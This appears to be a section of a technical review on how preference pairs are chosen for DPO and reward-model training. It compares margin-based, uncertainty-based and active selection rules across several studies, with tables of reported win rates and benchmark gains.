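
### How noise shrinks the rewards

In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) argue for selecting pairs with large margins. They assume that each label depends on the true margin plus a random error, which could come from careless annotators or a flawed judge model. The error is as likely to raise the margin as to lower it, but the two effects on the label probability don't cancel out.

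Suppose the true margin is 2, so the better response should win 88% of the time. The error adds or subtracts 2 with equal probability, giving a margin of 4 or 0. The better response then wins 98% or 50% of the time, or 74% on average. A reward model trained on these labels would learn a margin of 1.05, about half the true value. As the errors grow, the labels approach coin flips and the learned margin approaches zero. Deng and colleagues call this parameter shrinkage.

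Selecting large margins has the opposite effect. If a developer could see the noisy margins and kept only the pairs at 4, the reward model would learn a margin of 4, twice the true value. Deng and colleagues call this parameter inflation and propose using it to offset the shrinkage. They don't show that the two effects cancel, and they warn that if the model can rank every selected pair correctly, the loss keeps falling as the parameters grow. The developer then needs regularization or early stopping.

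Shrinkage alone doesn't explain why the trained model would give worse answers. If noise halves every reward, the ranking of the responses stays the same. In DPO, the best model depends on $r/\beta$, so halving the rewards has the same effect as doubling $\beta$. A developer could compensate by halving $\beta$, without discarding any data. The case for selection is stronger if noise distorts some rewards more than others.

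Changing $\beta$ also has risks. When Deng and colleagues lowered it from 0.1 to 0.01, training on 3,000 selected pairs matched training on the full dataset in one setting. In another, the models sometimes produced repeated or garbled text, and win rates fell by more than ten points.

### Near-zero and negative margins are different problems

Deng and colleagues separated two groups that a ranking by signed margin puts next to each other: pairs with margins near zero and pairs with strongly negative margins. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 2,000 pairs from each group, using margins from an external reward model and implicit margins from a small model they had trained with DPO. GPT-4 judged the results:

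| Selection | TL;DR | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| External margin, most positive | 66.3 | 82.3 | 91.2 |
| External margin, near zero | 42.0 | 76.5 | 73.3 |
| External margin, most negative | 22.0 | 69.8 | 25.8 |
| Implicit margin, most positive | 30.8 | 92.3 | 89.8 |
| Implicit margin, near zero | 43.0 | 81.3 | 77.1 |
| Implicit margin, most negative | 19.8 | 32.0 | 37.0 |
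| Both margins combined | 83.3 | 90.3 | 91.7 |
| Full data | 36.8 | 92.0 | 81.0 |

Pairs with near-zero margins did worse than randomly selected pairs in all six comparisons, but usually by only a few points. Pairs with strongly negative margins did far worse. Large positive margins weren't reliable either, because on TL;DR the pairs with the largest implicit margins did worse than both random selection and near-ties.

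The external and implicit margins were almost uncorrelated, so Deng and colleagues combine them in a method called BeeS. It converts each margin into a probability that the label is right, then combines the probabilities as if they were independent evidence:

$$P = \frac{p_1p_2}{p_1p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)}$$

Combining two probabilities of 0.9 gives 0.99, while combining 0.9 and 0.1 gives 0.5. The method therefore selects pairs on which both sources agree with the label. Training on 6,000 selected pairs, about 10% of the data, beat training on the full dataset in all four main tests with 8-billion-parameter models. Raw win rates were about 4 points higher, and length-adjusted win rates were 1.4 to 4.1 points higher.

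These results conflict with those of Qi, Xu and Jin. On UltraFeedback, with a tenth of the data and models of the same size, Deng and colleagues found that selecting pairs with large implicit margins gave a length-adjusted win rate of 19.3%, compared with 12.3% for random selection. In Qi, Xu and Jin's experiment, selecting pairs with large margins scored 0.8 points below random selection.

The scoring models may explain some of the difference in results. Deng and colleagues trained theirs on 2,000 pairs from the dataset they were filtering, while Qi, Xu and Jin used one that had already undergone extensive preference training elsewhere. The models being trained also came from different fine-tuning runs. Swapping the scoring models between the two experiments would show how much each of these differences contributes.

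### The error from labelling each pair once

Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, reach the same preference for large margins by a different route. If annotators would prefer the first response with probability $p$, the ideal training loss weights the two possible labels by $p$ and $1-p$. A dataset with one label per pair gives the recorded label a weight of 1 and the other a weight of 0. When the recorded label is the likelier one, the two losses differ by $(1-p)\,m$, where $m$ is the reward model's margin. The mean squared error over the dataset is

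$$\text{MSE} = \mathbb{E}\big[(1-p)^2\,m^2\big]$$

Lin, Lu and colleagues write this as a product:

$$\text{MSE} = \big[\text{Var}(p) + (1-\mathbb{E}[p])^2\big] \times \mathbb{E}[m^2]$$

The first factor is small when $p$ is high and similar across pairs. They conclude that developers should select pairs with large and consistent margins.

But splitting the average into a product requires $(1-p)^2$ and $m^2$ to be uncorrelated, and here $p$ is the sigmoid of $m$. Without the split, the squared error is 0 for an exact tie, because either label gives the same loss. It peaks at 0.078 at a margin of 1.28 and falls to 0.005 at a margin of 4. By this formula, large margins are therefore better than moderate ones, but there is no reason to drop near-ties. Including the labels that go against the prediction makes the average squared error $p(1-p)\,m^2$. This is the information in a comparison with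 one feature, so the error is largest where the label is most informative.

A separate check gives better evidence that labels are unreliable when margins are small. Lin, Lu and colleagues trained a reward model on HH-RLHF and had GPT-4 judge 512 of the training pairs twelve times each. GPT-4's judgments matched the original label less than half the time for the fifth of pairs with the smallest absolute margins, and 83% of the time for the fifth with the largest.

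They then trained new reward models on the pairs with the largest margins and used them to train language models by reinforcement learning. They also tried the same approach with DPO, using implicit margins. GPT-4 compared the answers with the chosen responses in the test data:

| Model and training | Full data | Best random subset | Best large-margin subset | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA-3B, reinforcement learning | 64.8 | 61.5 | 69.9 | 40% |
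| Llama-2-7B, reinforcement learning | 80.1 | 80.5 | 89.8 | 60% |
| Mistral-7B, reinforcement learning | 64.3 | 68.8 | 75.0 | 50% |
| Llama-2-7B, DPO | 66.8 | 62.2 | 73.6 | 60% |

The best share in each row is the one that did best on the test prompts, so the figures are somewhat optimistic. Performance usually fell when Lin, Lu and colleagues kept less than half of the data. They suggest the reward model learned too simple a preference from the remaining pairs.

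The reward models trained on large margins ranked held-out pairs about as accurately as those trained on random subsets, but their average confidence in the chosen response, which Lin, Lu and colleagues call calibrated accuracy, rose. This increase looks like the parameter inflation that Deng and colleagues describe. Larger rewards can also weaken the penalty for drifting from the reference model, so some of the improvement might come from a different balance between reward and drift.

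When Lin, Lu and colleagues kept the pairs with the smallest margins instead, reward-model accuracy fell below 50%, worse than guessing. Qi, Xu and Jin found the opposite on Anthropic's human preference data. The tenth of pairs with the smallest margins gave 70.5% accuracy on RewardBench, against 68.0% for a random tenth. The two experiments used different test sets, and only Lin, Lu and colleagues computed margins with a model trained on the pairs being ranked.

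### Difficulty and model capacity

To support their view that some correctly labelled pairs exceed a model's capacity, Gao and colleagues looked at the order in which models learn pairs. They define a pair's learned step as the training step after which its implicit margin stays above 0.4. They measured it for 300 held-out UltraFeedback pairs, using four models of 2 to 9 billion parameters and ten training subsets for each.

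The order in which the models learned the pairs was very similar across the 40 runs. Measuring the learned step requires scoring every pair throughout training, so Gao and colleagues use the loss on held-out pairs as a substitute. This loss had a correlation of 0.92 to 0.93 with the average learned step for each model. Difficulty therefore seems to be a fairly stable property of a pair. But a reversed label would also be hard to learn in every run, so the stable order doesn't show that the difficult pairs are correctly labelled.

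They next trained four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on UltraFeedback and on a smaller, cleaner dataset. The difficult pairs made all four models worse on both datasets, lowering the win rate on UltraFeedback by 9.4% overall. Shuffling the easy pairs worked about as well as presenting them from easiest to hardest, so most of the benefit came from leaving out the difficult pairs. Changing the learning rate or mixing random pairs into every batch didn't prevent the decline.

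Keeping the easiest half of UltraFeedback raised the length-adjusted win rate of Mistral-7B from 15.1% to 27.1%, and that of Llama-3-8B from 18.2% to 24.9%. Reversing labels that were wrong according to an external reward model raised the win rates by only 0.3 and 0.9 points. The selection method first trains six models, each on half of the data, which takes about as much computation as three passes over the full dataset. Models trained on the selected data also tend to produce longer answers.

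The main evidence for a capacity limit is that larger models did best when a larger share of the data was kept. Gao and colleagues estimated the best share for each model by fitting a parabola to the results of ten runs. A ranking made by 3-billion-parameter models also helped a 7-billion-parameter model, but less than a ranking made by models of its own size.

Results from Deng and colleagues fit this pattern. Training on 10% of the data instead of all of it raised the length-adjusted win rate by 6.5 points for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, but by only 0.2 points for the 14-billion-parameter version. A model's ability before preference training may matter as well as its size. Deng and colleagues also tested a rule that keeps pairs whose two responses are about equally predictable from the prompt. The rule beat random selection by 3.4 and 5.5 points for a Llama-3 model that already followed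 instructions well, but the differences were 1.6 and −0.5 points for a weaker model of the same size.

Their training curves are harder to reconcile with a capacity limit. The loss fell as fast on pairs with strongly negative margins as on pairs with strongly positive ones, but it fell slowly on near-ties. So the 3-billion-parameter model could fit the harmful pairs easily, though it may have memorized them without learning anything general.

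Whether a difficult pair helps or harms can also depend on the training method. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* reports that difficult pairs often make models worse under preference training but help when the model learns to imitate the chosen response. If so, the chosen response can be useful for training even when its comparison with the rejected one isn't. The paper also reports that training on easy pairs before difficult ones works better than a random order, whereas Gao and colleagues found little benefit from the order itself.

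### Measuring the gap with an oracle

In most of these experiments, a small margin could reflect two similar responses or a mistake by the scoring model. Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues try to isolate difficulty in *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?* by treating a reward model as an oracle whose scores are the true rewards. They compare easy and hard pairs for training reward models, for DPO and for GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that scores several responses to the same prompt against one another.

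Easier pairs, which have larger reward gaps, consistently gave better results, especially for smaller base models. The advantage persisted when the reward estimates were noisy. Training on the easiest 20% of pairs often matched or beat training on all of them.

Wibisono and colleagues describe the earlier findings as contradictory and treat other factors as confounders to remove. Their result is the best evidence that a large true gap helps. It doesn't refute Yang and colleagues, because they selected pairs by the trained model's own margin, which can be small even when the true gap is large.

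### The gap or the quality of the chosen response

A large gap in quality might help because the comparison is clear or because the chosen response is very good. The Delta Learning Hypothesis, which Geng and colleagues proposed in 2025, favours the first explanation. It holds that the difference in quality between the two responses matters more than how good either one is. A pair scored 4 and 2 out of 10 should then be about as useful as a pair scored 9 and 7. The Bradley-Terry model makes this plausible, since it depends only on the difference between the rewards. Even if both responses are worse than what the model being trained can already write, training on the comparison can still improve its answers.

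*What Matters in Data for DPO?*, also from 2025, instead finds that the quality of the chosen response matters most. If so, the pair scored 9 and 7 is more useful, and replacing the 7 with a 2 should add little. DPO learns from the text itself, so a higher-quality chosen response gives the model a better example to follow as well as a higher reward.

The two explanations are hard to separate in ordinary data because picking the best of several responses as the chosen one raises both its quality and the expected gap between it and the rejected response. The large-margin results above could therefore come from either. A cleaner test would vary the quality of the chosen response while holding the gap constant, then vary the gap while holding that quality constant.

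The Alignment Data Map describes the responses to a prompt separately by their mean quality and their variability. If one prompt has four responses scored 9, 9, 8 and 8, their mean is high, but no two differ by more than 1 point. If another has responses scored 9, 7, 3 and 1, the top score is the same and the mean is lower, but the best and worst differ by 8 points. A selection rule would select the first prompt if it ranked prompts by mean and the second if it ranked them by gap.

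### What could reconcile the results

Distinguishing the true gap between two responses from the model's current margin resolves some of the disagreement. For the two equally good poems, the gap and the margin are both near zero. For the election pair, the true gap is large but the model's margin of −3 favors the worse response, so a label is likely to be correct and to give the model new information.

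Yang and colleagues' pool probably contained many pairs in which one response was clearly better but the model couldn't yet tell which. The model agreed with PairRM on 54% to 55% of the pairs in the small-margin selections and on only 61% to 63% in the large-margin ones. Its margin therefore predicted PairRM's preference poorly.

This suggests looking for pairs with a large true gap and a small model margin. Huang, Wu and colleagues, in *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for LLM Alignment?*, note that explicit and implicit margins often rate the same data in contradictory ways. Their measure, alignment potential, combines the two to estimate how far the model's margin is from where it should be. If an accurate external reward model gives the honest election answer a lead of 3 and the implicit margin is −3, the distance is 6, and the pair is rated very valuable. BeeS uses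 the same two kinds of margin but assigns a probability of zero to any pair with either margin below −2, so it would discard this one. Huang and colleagues' approach depends more heavily on the external reward model being right.

The possible explanations have had unequal testing:

| Explanation | Evidence | Tested directly? |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the margin | On TL;DR, the largest external margins scored 35.5 points higher than the largest implicit ones in Deng and colleagues' experiment | Yes, for external and implicit margins |
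| Before or after labelling | Yang and colleagues selected before labelling; most of the evidence for large margins comes from pruning afterwards | No comparison on the same pool |
| Label noise | GPT-4 often disagreed with labels on small-margin pairs, but reversing hard labels didn't help Gao and colleagues | Partly |
| Model capacity | Larger models could use a larger share of difficult pairs | Yes, up to 14 billion parameters |
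| Reward model or language model | Easier pairs helped both in Wibisono and colleagues' experiments | Yes, with oracle rewards |

The last row doesn't contradict Zhao and Jun's guarantee for near-ties. That guarantee concerns ranking every pair correctly with repeated labels, while the experiments above mostly use one label per pair and measure success by average performance.

The timing of selection could matter because a margin has no sign until the pair is labelled. In Yang and colleagues' large-margin selections, 37% to 39% of the labels went against the model's prediction, making those margins negative. Deng and colleagues found that pairs with strongly negative margins were very harmful, so including them might explain why selecting large margins worked badly before labelling and well afterwards. But PairRM both labelled and graded Yang and colleagues' data, so correcting the model's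 confident mistakes should have raised the model's scores. Testing this explanation would require labelling the whole pool and applying each selection rule to the same pairs twice, once with the signs of the margins hidden and once with them visible.

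## Does any criterion beat random selection?

Doubts about selecting preference pairs date back almost to the start of the practice. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players from people's choices between short video clips. They asked for labels on the pairs where the predictions of an ensemble of reward models varied most. This rule, which they described as a crude approximation, gave worse results than random selection on some tasks.

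Gleave and Irving (2022) had no more success with language models in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, where choosing pairs by the uncertainty of an ensemble of reward models did no better than choosing at random. The ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, but its epistemic uncertainty was only weakly correlated with its errors. Gleave and Irving suspected that the reward models were too alike, because they had fine-tuned them all from one pretrained model.

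Two studies from 2026 repeat the comparison with recent models and reach opposite conclusions.

### Selecting from one model's own responses

Oh and colleagues compared random selection in online DPO with Muldrew and colleagues' two-stage rule, which selects for high-entropy prompts and then for large margins. Both methods had the same labelling budget.

The four models had 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. The prompts came from the harmlessness and helpfulness parts of HH-RLHF and from UltraFeedback, with 10,000 examples from each. The judges ranged from DeBERTa, a small and fairly weak reward model, through two larger reward models, Skywork and Beaver, to three sizes of GPT-5. The judge that labelled the pairs also compared the trained model's responses with those of the model before preference training.

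This gives 27 combinations of dataset, judge and model, with three training runs for each method. Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of them:

| Judge | Combinations | Random higher | Active selection higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| Skywork | 9 | 4 | 5 |
| Beaver | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| GPT-5 family | 6 | 6 | 0 |

Oh and colleagues conclude that active selection offers little or no benefit. But with the GPT-5 judges, active selection did worse than random selection, by 3.4 to 18.7 points, and in most cases the variation between runs is too small to explain the gap. With the full GPT-5 as judge, the 7-billion-parameter model's win rate was 54.7% after random selection and 49.0% after active selection, which left it no better than it was before preference training.

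Active selection also took about 20 times as long as random selection. One cycle of choosing pairs and updating the model took 181 seconds on one GPU, compared with 9 seconds for random selection. The extra time went on generating and scoring candidates. Three minutes of GPU time costs little compared with a batch of human labels, but here another model did the labelling.

The exception is training runs that went badly wrong. For Gemma-2B on the harmlessness data, with Beaver as judge, average accuracy on Oh and colleagues' seven general benchmarks fell by 9.55 points with random selection (standard deviation 15.90) and rose by 0.06 points with active selection (standard deviation 0.36). The random-selection figures are about what one would see if one run lost 28 points and the other two hardly changed.

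A model can have a high win rate despite such a collapse. In one Gemma-2B run with the Beaver judge, the model answered all 16 sample prompts with an empty string by step 500, yet its win rate was above 70%. A Llama model trained with DeBERTa as judge answered a question about naphthalene by saying that an election had not been rigged.

The evidence is thin for Oh and colleagues' suggestion that active selection may make fragile training runs more stable. Average losses exceeded 9 points in six of the 27 combinations with random selection and in three with active selection. On UltraFeedback, each method had three such losses. With Llama-3.2-3B and the DeBERTa judge on that dataset, active selection lost 9.42 points while random selection gained 1.11. If each of these average losses reflects a single bad run, random selection had six bad runs out of 81 and active selection had three, a difference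 that could easily be chance.

The study tests only one selection rule, whose second stage picks pairs on which the model is already confident. The results are therefore not evidence against choosing near-ties, BALD or D-optimal design, and the study doesn't test diversity. The results are consistent with Lin and colleagues' finding that the same rule fell behind random selection after the first round.

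### Selecting from the responses of thirty models

*ActiveUltraFeedback* starts from a much more varied pool. Thirty open models, with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters, each answer about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts. A selection method picks two responses to each prompt, and a large judge model scores them to decide which is labeled chosen and which is labeled rejected.

Four of the nine methods make no use of predicted rewards:

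- Random picks two responses uniformly.
- MaxMin has the judge score all 30 responses and pairs the best with the worst.
- The UltraFeedback method builds pairs in the same way as the binarized dataset, so the judge scores four responses per prompt.
- DeltaQwen pairs responses from a 32-billion-parameter and a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and treats the larger model's response as chosen without asking for a label.

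The other five use an ensemble of 20 small networks, which the researchers update after every 64 prompts. From the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$ of a response's predicted rewards, they compute the bounds

$$\overline{r} = \mu + \kappa s, \qquad \underline{r} = \mu - \kappa s$$

where the constant $\kappa$ sets how wide the interval is.

InfoMax considers only uncertainty. It picks the pair with the widest interval for the probability that one response beats the other. Double Thompson sampling (DTS) draws a random reward for each response within that response's bounds, takes the response with the highest draw, and repeats the process to pick a second. MaxMinLCB picks the response with the best worst-case chance of winning, then the rival most likely to beat it in that worst case.

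The last two methods are the researchers' own, and both are designed to find pairs of responses with a large gap in quality. Double reverse Thompson sampling (DRTS) takes the highest-scoring response from one random draw and the lowest-scoring from another. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest possible gap, $\overline{r}_1 - \underline{r}_2$.

Suppose a prompt has four responses, with reward intervals of 3.8 to 4.2 for A, 3.6 to 4.0 for B, 0 to 2 for C and −1 to 1 for D. InfoMax compares C with D, because C's chance of beating D could be from 27% to 95%. DTS and MaxMinLCB compare A with B, the two best responses. DeltaUCB compares A with D, whose rewards could differ by as much as 5.2, and DRTS picks the same pair about three-quarters of the time.

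### Results for the fine-tuned model

The researchers used each method's pairs to train the same 8-billion-parameter model with DPO. They tested it on school mathematics, following precise instructions, avoiding common misconceptions, and AlpacaEval 2. The table gives the average gain in points over the model before preference training, along with the judge's average scores for the selected responses on a scale of 1 to 5:

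| Method | Chosen score | Rejected score | Gain, all four benchmarks | Gain without AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaQwen | 4.5 | 2.9 | 13.7 | 7.7 |
| DRTS | 4.8 | 2.0 | 12.7 | 8.3 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.7 | 2.1 | 12.0 | 6.7 |
| MaxMin | 4.9 | 1.6 | 11.1 | 5.2 |
| Random | 4.5 | 3.6 | 4.6 | 3.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.7 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| DTS | 4.9 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
| InfoMax | 3.7 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
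| MaxMinLCB | 4.9 | 4.7 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

The four methods that produced the largest gaps between chosen and rejected responses also produced the best models. The three ensemble methods designed to reduce uncertainty or find the best responses did worse than random selection. DTS had slightly better chosen responses than DRTS but gained 10 points less, which favours the Delta Learning Hypothesis over the view that the quality of the chosen response matters most.

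These gains held up reasonably well in repeat runs. Over five random seeds, DRTS averaged 11.4 points and DeltaUCB 10.1, both more than twice the 4.6 points from random selection's single run. But the advantage in following instructions disappeared, with DRTS averaging 2.5 points on that benchmark over the five seeds, compared with 2.8 for random selection.

### Results for the reward model

The researchers also trained a separate reward model on each set of pairs and tested it on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for ranking responses. They repeated the experiment with prompts from Skywork, a dataset for reward models, with the UltraFeedback and Skywork prompts combined, and with Tulu 3, a mixture of 272,000 prompts. The gains in points were:

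| Method | UltraFeedback prompts | Skywork prompts | Combined | Tulu 3 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaUCB | 33.9 | 26.2 | 29.2 | 38.3 |
| MaxMin | 31.8 | 32.5 | 32.5 | 34.4 |
| DRTS | 31.2 | 25.6 | 30.9 | 34.8 |
| InfoMax | 29.7 | 24.4 | 30.0 | 30.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 28.7 | 23.4 | 24.0 | 34.3 |
| Random | 27.8 | 22.3 | 26.9 | 36.0 |
| MaxMinLCB | 23.0 | 18.4 | 21.9 | 26.4 |
| DTS | 22.4 | 21.9 | 24.7 | 24.3 |
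| DeltaQwen | 10.0 | 12.9 | 15.3 | 8.5 |

DeltaQwen falls from first place to last. The researchers blame the lack of diversity in its data, since the same two models write every pair. A reward model trained on such pairs could learn to recognize which model wrote a response instead of judging how good it is.

InfoMax tied for last place in fine-tuning, but for reward models it beat random selection on three of the four sets of prompts. Shen and colleagues, who compared eight rules, and Melo and colleagues, who tested BAL-PM, also found that rules using uncertainty helped to train reward models. Uncertainty may be more useful for training reward models than for choosing DPO pairs.

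Random selection is also much more competitive here. On the Tulu 3 prompts, it beat every method except DeltaUCB.

Even the researchers' own methods have an uncertain lead over random selection. Over five seeds with the UltraFeedback prompts, DRTS gained an average of 27.7 points and DeltaUCB 28.2, about the same as the 27.8 from random selection's single run. These averages are well below the 31.2 and 33.9 in the table, possibly because the researchers tuned the ensemble separately for fine-tuning and for reward models, and the repeat runs used different settings from the main ones. The tuning also favours the ensemble methods, because the researchers chose among up to twelve combinations of settings by their benchmark results, while random selection has no such settings to tune.

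### What "one-sixth of the data" means

*ActiveUltraFeedback* claims comparable or better results with as little as one-sixth of the annotated data. Language models trained with DPO on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs from DRTS or DeltaUCB scored higher than those trained on 60,000 pairs from random selection, the UltraFeedback method or the older ensemble methods. They also beat a model trained on the original UltraFeedback dataset.

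The claim doesn't apply to reward models, which needed about 40,000 pairs to match training on the full dataset without active selection. It also leaves out DeltaQwen, which needs no labels and gave the best DPO result on these prompts.

The researchers acknowledge that the saving is in labels rather than computation. Generating all 30 responses to every prompt took about 600 GPU-hours, scoring them took another 600, and running the selection loop took 32. Random selection needs only two responses per prompt. By a rough calculation from these figures, producing and scoring 60,000 random pairs would take about 80 GPU-hours, while producing 10,000 DRTS pairs would take about 110, because every prompt still needs 30 responses. Training on fewer pairs would offset some of the difference. If people supply the labels, saving 50,000 of them would be worth far more than 30 GPU-hours.

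The ensemble also benefits from preference data that the label count doesn't include, because its networks are built on a strong reward model already trained on such data. In a specialized field without such a model, the ensemble's first few thousand predictions of quality would probably be worse.

The advantage also depends on the training algorithm. The researchers repeated the experiment with IPO, which replaces DPO's loss with a squared error, and SimPO, which drops the reference model and averages log-probabilities over the length of each response:

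| Method | DPO | IPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.6 | 12.3 | 16.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 3.6 | 13.5 | 18.1 |
| DRTS | 12.7 | 15.8 | 18.1 |
| DeltaUCB | 12.0 | 12.6 | 17.5 |
| InfoMax | 1.6 | −26.4 | 1.3 |

Under SimPO, DRTS led random selection by only 1.5 points, equal to the standard deviation between training runs. Switching from DPO to SimPO improved the results of random selection by 12 points, more than any selection method improved results under DPO. With InfoMax under IPO, accuracy in school mathematics fell from 75.8% to about 0.1%.

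### Tests on reasoning tasks

Two sets of experiments suggest that selection can help when a model writes its own responses, although the results from Oh and colleagues might seem to show that it never does.

Xu and colleagues trained two models over four rounds, with 300 labels per round, on school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH) and physics questions (WebInstruct). GPT-5 labelled the pairs with the correct answers in front of it. Their paper promotes CoAct, a method that adds pairs labelled by the model itself and newly generated questions, so its headline results don't compare selection rules alone. The baselines do, because they differ only in which pairs receive labels. Accuracy after the fourth round was:

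| Model and task | Before training | Random | Entropy | Entropy and preference certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | 23.5 | 34.6 | 36.6 | 39.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, MATH | 4.6 | 12.1 | 12.9 | 13.1 |
| Llama-3-8B, WebInstruct | 7.7 | 9.6 | 10.1 | 14.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, GSM8K | 88.4 | 93.6 | 94.0 | 94.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 69.2 | 70.9 | 70.1 | 70.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, WebInstruct | 35.9 | 44.1 | 47.8 | 52.5 |

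Both rules beat random selection in five of the six rows. Entropy's results are easier to interpret, because it is unclear whether the certainty rule picked large or small margins. Entropy's lead was mostly below 2 points, and the table gives no measure of variation between runs. The combined rule led by about 5 points in two rows and by 8 in another.

Most of CoAct's 9-point lead over random selection on GSM8K came from the additional data rather than from how it chose pairs to label. Without that data, CoAct scored 36.4% on GSM8K, 12.0% on MATH and 13.5% on WebInstruct with Llama-3-8B. These scores are better than random selection on two tasks but worse than the combined rule on all three.

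Xu and colleagues observe that the choice of method matters less for stronger models, but their results suggest that room for improvement on the task matters more than model strength. For Qwen3-4B, the combined rule beat random selection by only 1 point on GSM8K, where the model started at 88%, but by more than 8 points on WebInstruct, where it started at 36%.

### DOTA and a direct test of coverage

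The second set of experiments comes from *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs* (2026), by Zhang, Wang and colleagues, who call their method DOTA. They are a different team from the Zhang and colleagues who studied truncated influence. In each of three rounds, the current model answers questions from a pool, a reward model labels the pairs of answers, and the model trains on pairs from 30% of the questions.

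DOTA selects questions before the model answers them. It groups similar questions into clusters, tries some from each, and scores the resulting pairs by

$$\text{PFP} = \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$$

This "preference perplexity" is high when the model assigns a higher probability to the rejected response than to the chosen one. DOTA then draws more questions from clusters with a high average score, to find the model's mistakes, and gives a bonus to clusters it has rarely sampled, to add variety.

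The table gives average accuracy on nine benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, using questions from HH-RLHF for training. All the selection rules train on 30% of the questions, but some need labels for the whole pool first:

| Rule | Questions labelled | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 30% | 39.3 | 49.4 | 42.9 |
| Equal numbers from every cluster | 30% | 39.7 | 49.5 | 43.3 |
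| DOTA | 30% | 42.8 | 52.6 | 45.6 |
| Largest implicit margins (SeRA) | All | 39.6 | 50.0 | 43.4 |
| Implicit and external margins (Deng and colleagues) | All | 41.6 | 51.5 | 44.8 |
| No selection | All | 42.4 | 52.9 | 45.8 |

DOTA scored 2.7 to 3.5 points higher than random selection and used 3% to 7% more computation. It roughly matched training on the whole pool.

The second row tests diversity directly, which Oh and colleagues did not do. Spreading the labels evenly over clusters raised accuracy by no more than 0.4 points. Random selection already draws from each cluster roughly in proportion to its size, so it may provide most of the coverage these models need. Always choosing the cluster with the highest preference perplexity, without exploring others, raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1.6 points. Combining the two criteria worked better than using either alone.

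The theoretical argument for DOTA's score has a gap. If the developer refreshes the reference model often, implicit margins stay near zero, so the DPO gradient weights every pair by about one half. The size of the update then depends on the gradient of the preference perplexity. Zhang and colleagues infer that pairs with a higher preference perplexity have larger gradients, but a function can have a high value and a small gradient at the same point.

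Length may explain some of the score's effect. A response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so longer responses usually have lower values. If every token had a log-probability of −1, a chosen response of 300 tokens paired with a rejected one of 200 would score 100, and swapping the lengths would give −100. DOTA may therefore tend to select questions for which the reward model gives longer answers higher rewards. Training on these questions could improve results with a judge that rates long answers more highly, but length is a less obvious explanation for higher accuracy in mathematics and coding.

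One set of figures in the DOTA paper looks like a copying error. A version of DOTA that clusters questions without first adapting the text representations has the same accuracy as random selection, to two decimal places, for all three models. Elsewhere in the paper, a version without this adaptation scores 1 to 3 points above random selection on open-ended tasks. DOTA's advantage appears with all three models and in tests with a second reward model, but an independent replication would be useful.

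### How the two main studies can both be right

The rule that failed for Oh and colleagues and the two that *ActiveUltraFeedback* recommends all select pairs with large predicted gaps before labelling. The difference in results is therefore more likely to come from the experimental conditions than from the criterion.

A rule can find large gaps only if the pool contains them. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, the best and worst of the 30 responses to a prompt differed by 3.3 points on average, compared with about 1 point for a random pair. A good rule could more than triple the gap. The researchers also tried DRTS on smaller pools:

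| Models writing the responses | Average gain with DRTS |
|---|---|
| All 30 | 11.2 |
| 5 largest and 5 smallest | 9.0 |
| 15 smallest | 7.3 |
| 15 largest | 1.7 |

With only the largest models, nearly all of the benefit disappeared, and the result was worse than random selection from the full pool. In Oh and colleagues' study, a single small model wrote every response to a prompt. They don't report how much the responses differed in quality, but the gaps were probably narrower than those among responses from 30 models of very different sizes.

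The source of the responses also matters because DPO trains on the text itself. A pool of responses from 30 models includes answers far better than an 8-billion-parameter model would usually write, along with mistakes it would rarely make. When a model trains only on its own responses, selection can't supply better examples than the model already produces.

Oh and colleagues similarly argue that a model's own responses are already relevant to its training, so a random pair is informative enough. This can't be the whole explanation, since the models in the DOTA and CoAct experiments also wrote their own responses. But Xu and colleagues' tasks have right and wrong answers, so two responses from one model can differ greatly in quality.

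The source of the predicted gap probably also matters. Oh and colleagues used the model's own implicit reward margins, which are unreliable early in training, while *ActiveUltraFeedback* built its predictions on an existing reward model. In the DOTA experiments, where the pool came from the model's own responses, selecting by implicit margins alone beat random selection by about half a point. Adding the external reward model's margins raised the lead to about 2 points. That comparison used labels for the whole pool, so the benefit might be smaller when selection has to happen before labelling.

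The studies also measure success differently. Oh and colleagues aimed for a higher win rate and used benchmarks to detect damage. *ActiveUltraFeedback* counted gains on benchmarks, one of which was itself a win rate. The two measures can give opposite results for the same models. With GPT-5-mini as judge on the harmlessness data, all three of Oh and colleagues' models had a higher win rate under random selection, but their benchmark accuracy was 0.2 to 1.1 points better under active selection.

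## Why the choice is left to experiment, and how to run one

Oh and colleagues and *ActiveUltraFeedback* reached opposite results with different pools, models and reward estimates. A developer starting a new project will have yet another combination, so neither result settles which rule to use. The argument for settling it by experiment runs as follows:

1. Every guarantee for a selection rule rests on assumptions, such as calibrated predictions for entropy or a representative validation set for influence.
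2. Whether these assumptions hold depends on how noisy the labels are, how varied the pool is, what the model already knows and how many labels the budget allows.
3. The developer doesn't know most of this before buying labels.
4. The developer therefore has to try the rules to find out which one works.

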